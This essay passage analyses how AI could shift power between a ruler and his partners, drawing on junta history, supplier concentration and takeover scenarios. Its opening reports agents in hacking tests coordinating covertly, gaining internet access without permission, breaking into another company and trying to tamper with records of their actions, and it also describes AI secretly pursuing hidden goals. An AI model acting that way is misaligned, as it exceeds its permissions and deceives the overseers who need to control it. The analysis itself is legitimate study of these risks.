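AI can serve as a loyal workforce or an impartial enforcer only if it does what its controller intends, and the models of 2026 do not do so reliably. Chan and colleagues note that these models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents hacking tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into another company and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

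Officers often fail to unite against a chairman because they cannot safely find out who else would join them, but these agents found a way to communicate within a test designed to keep them apart. They were not trying to overthrow anyone, but an automated army that could organize itself without orders would threaten its commander in a way that few human armies do.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because even the harshest ruler cannot threaten or compel a machine as he can a person. But he has less need to compel it if training usually makes it obedient, so the prediction depends on how often training fails and whether he notices in time.

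Unreliable AI protects the partners only if the chairman knows that it is unreliable. Davidson told AXRP that a president who believed an AI-run army was loyal to him might use it for a coup even if the AI was secretly pursuing other goals. The coup could succeed and the AI might later remove him, but his partners would already have lost their power and would have little reason to expect it back. Papadopoulos also misjudged Ioannidis's loyalty, but his mistake did not help the colleagues Ioannidis had been watching for him.

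### Rival systems

The partners would be safer if each had access to AI about as good as the chairman's. Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had such systems. It recommends sharing them widely, except for the most dangerous military and hacking abilities. Chan and colleagues also think the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power.

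Whether it does depends partly on how many independent suppliers there are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of the AI that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025, and warns that if those services failed, many companies could fail together. Three suppliers are still far better than one, because most of the gain comes from adding the second. In the five-partner example, moving from one model to two raised the chance of removing the chairman from 0.75 to 0.94.

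Small differences between suppliers could also grow. Chan and his co-authors calculate that once AI does all the research needed to improve AI, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared. They draw on estimates from three areas of research, but stress that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power, for instance, might prevent the acceleration. If progress did become that fast, a partner whose system was three months behind would be missing as much progress as now takes two and a half years. A balance between rivals might then last only until one of them pulled ahead, and each would know this in advance.

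### Where the comparison with juntas breaks down

Postwar juntas may be poor guides to AI companies. Junta members had already broken the law and had no court above them, whereas a company's executives still answer to boards, shareholders and judges. An executive who loses a fight with his chief usually keeps his freedom and his savings. In the bargaining example, an officer needed a 0.80 chance of success before acting, partly because he would lose 20 if he failed. If he would lose only 1, he would act when his chance was above about 0.45. Executives should therefore be quicker than officers to resist a rising leader, at least while the courts still work.

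Companies have also rarely seized countries. Davidson told AXRP that the known cases mostly involve rich American firms in very poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the original "banana republic". He knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. Arms manufacturers needed soldiers to use the weapons, and the soldiers worked for the state. An army also bought from several firms, which would have had to conspire. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles, though there is no precedent for this.

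In established democracies, unlike most of the countries that juntas ruled, soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be, so a general who wants to stage a coup has trouble finding anyone to join him. The head of government there is more likely to remove the checks on his power one at a time. The chairman of a junta faces fewer checks, and they come from his own partners. The comparison with juntas is therefore closest for a group that no longer answers to courts or voters, and weakest for a dispute in a company boardroom today.

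Past strongmen may also be a poor guide to how long an AI-backed ruler would last. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if people did not age. This suggests that other threats, such as coups, revolts and invasions, end most dictatorships first. Loyal AI might protect a ruler against coups and revolts, but he would still need some things from outsiders. If his country could not make its own advanced chips, it would have to buy them abroad, and foreign suppliers could refuse to sell to a chairman who had just jailed his partners.
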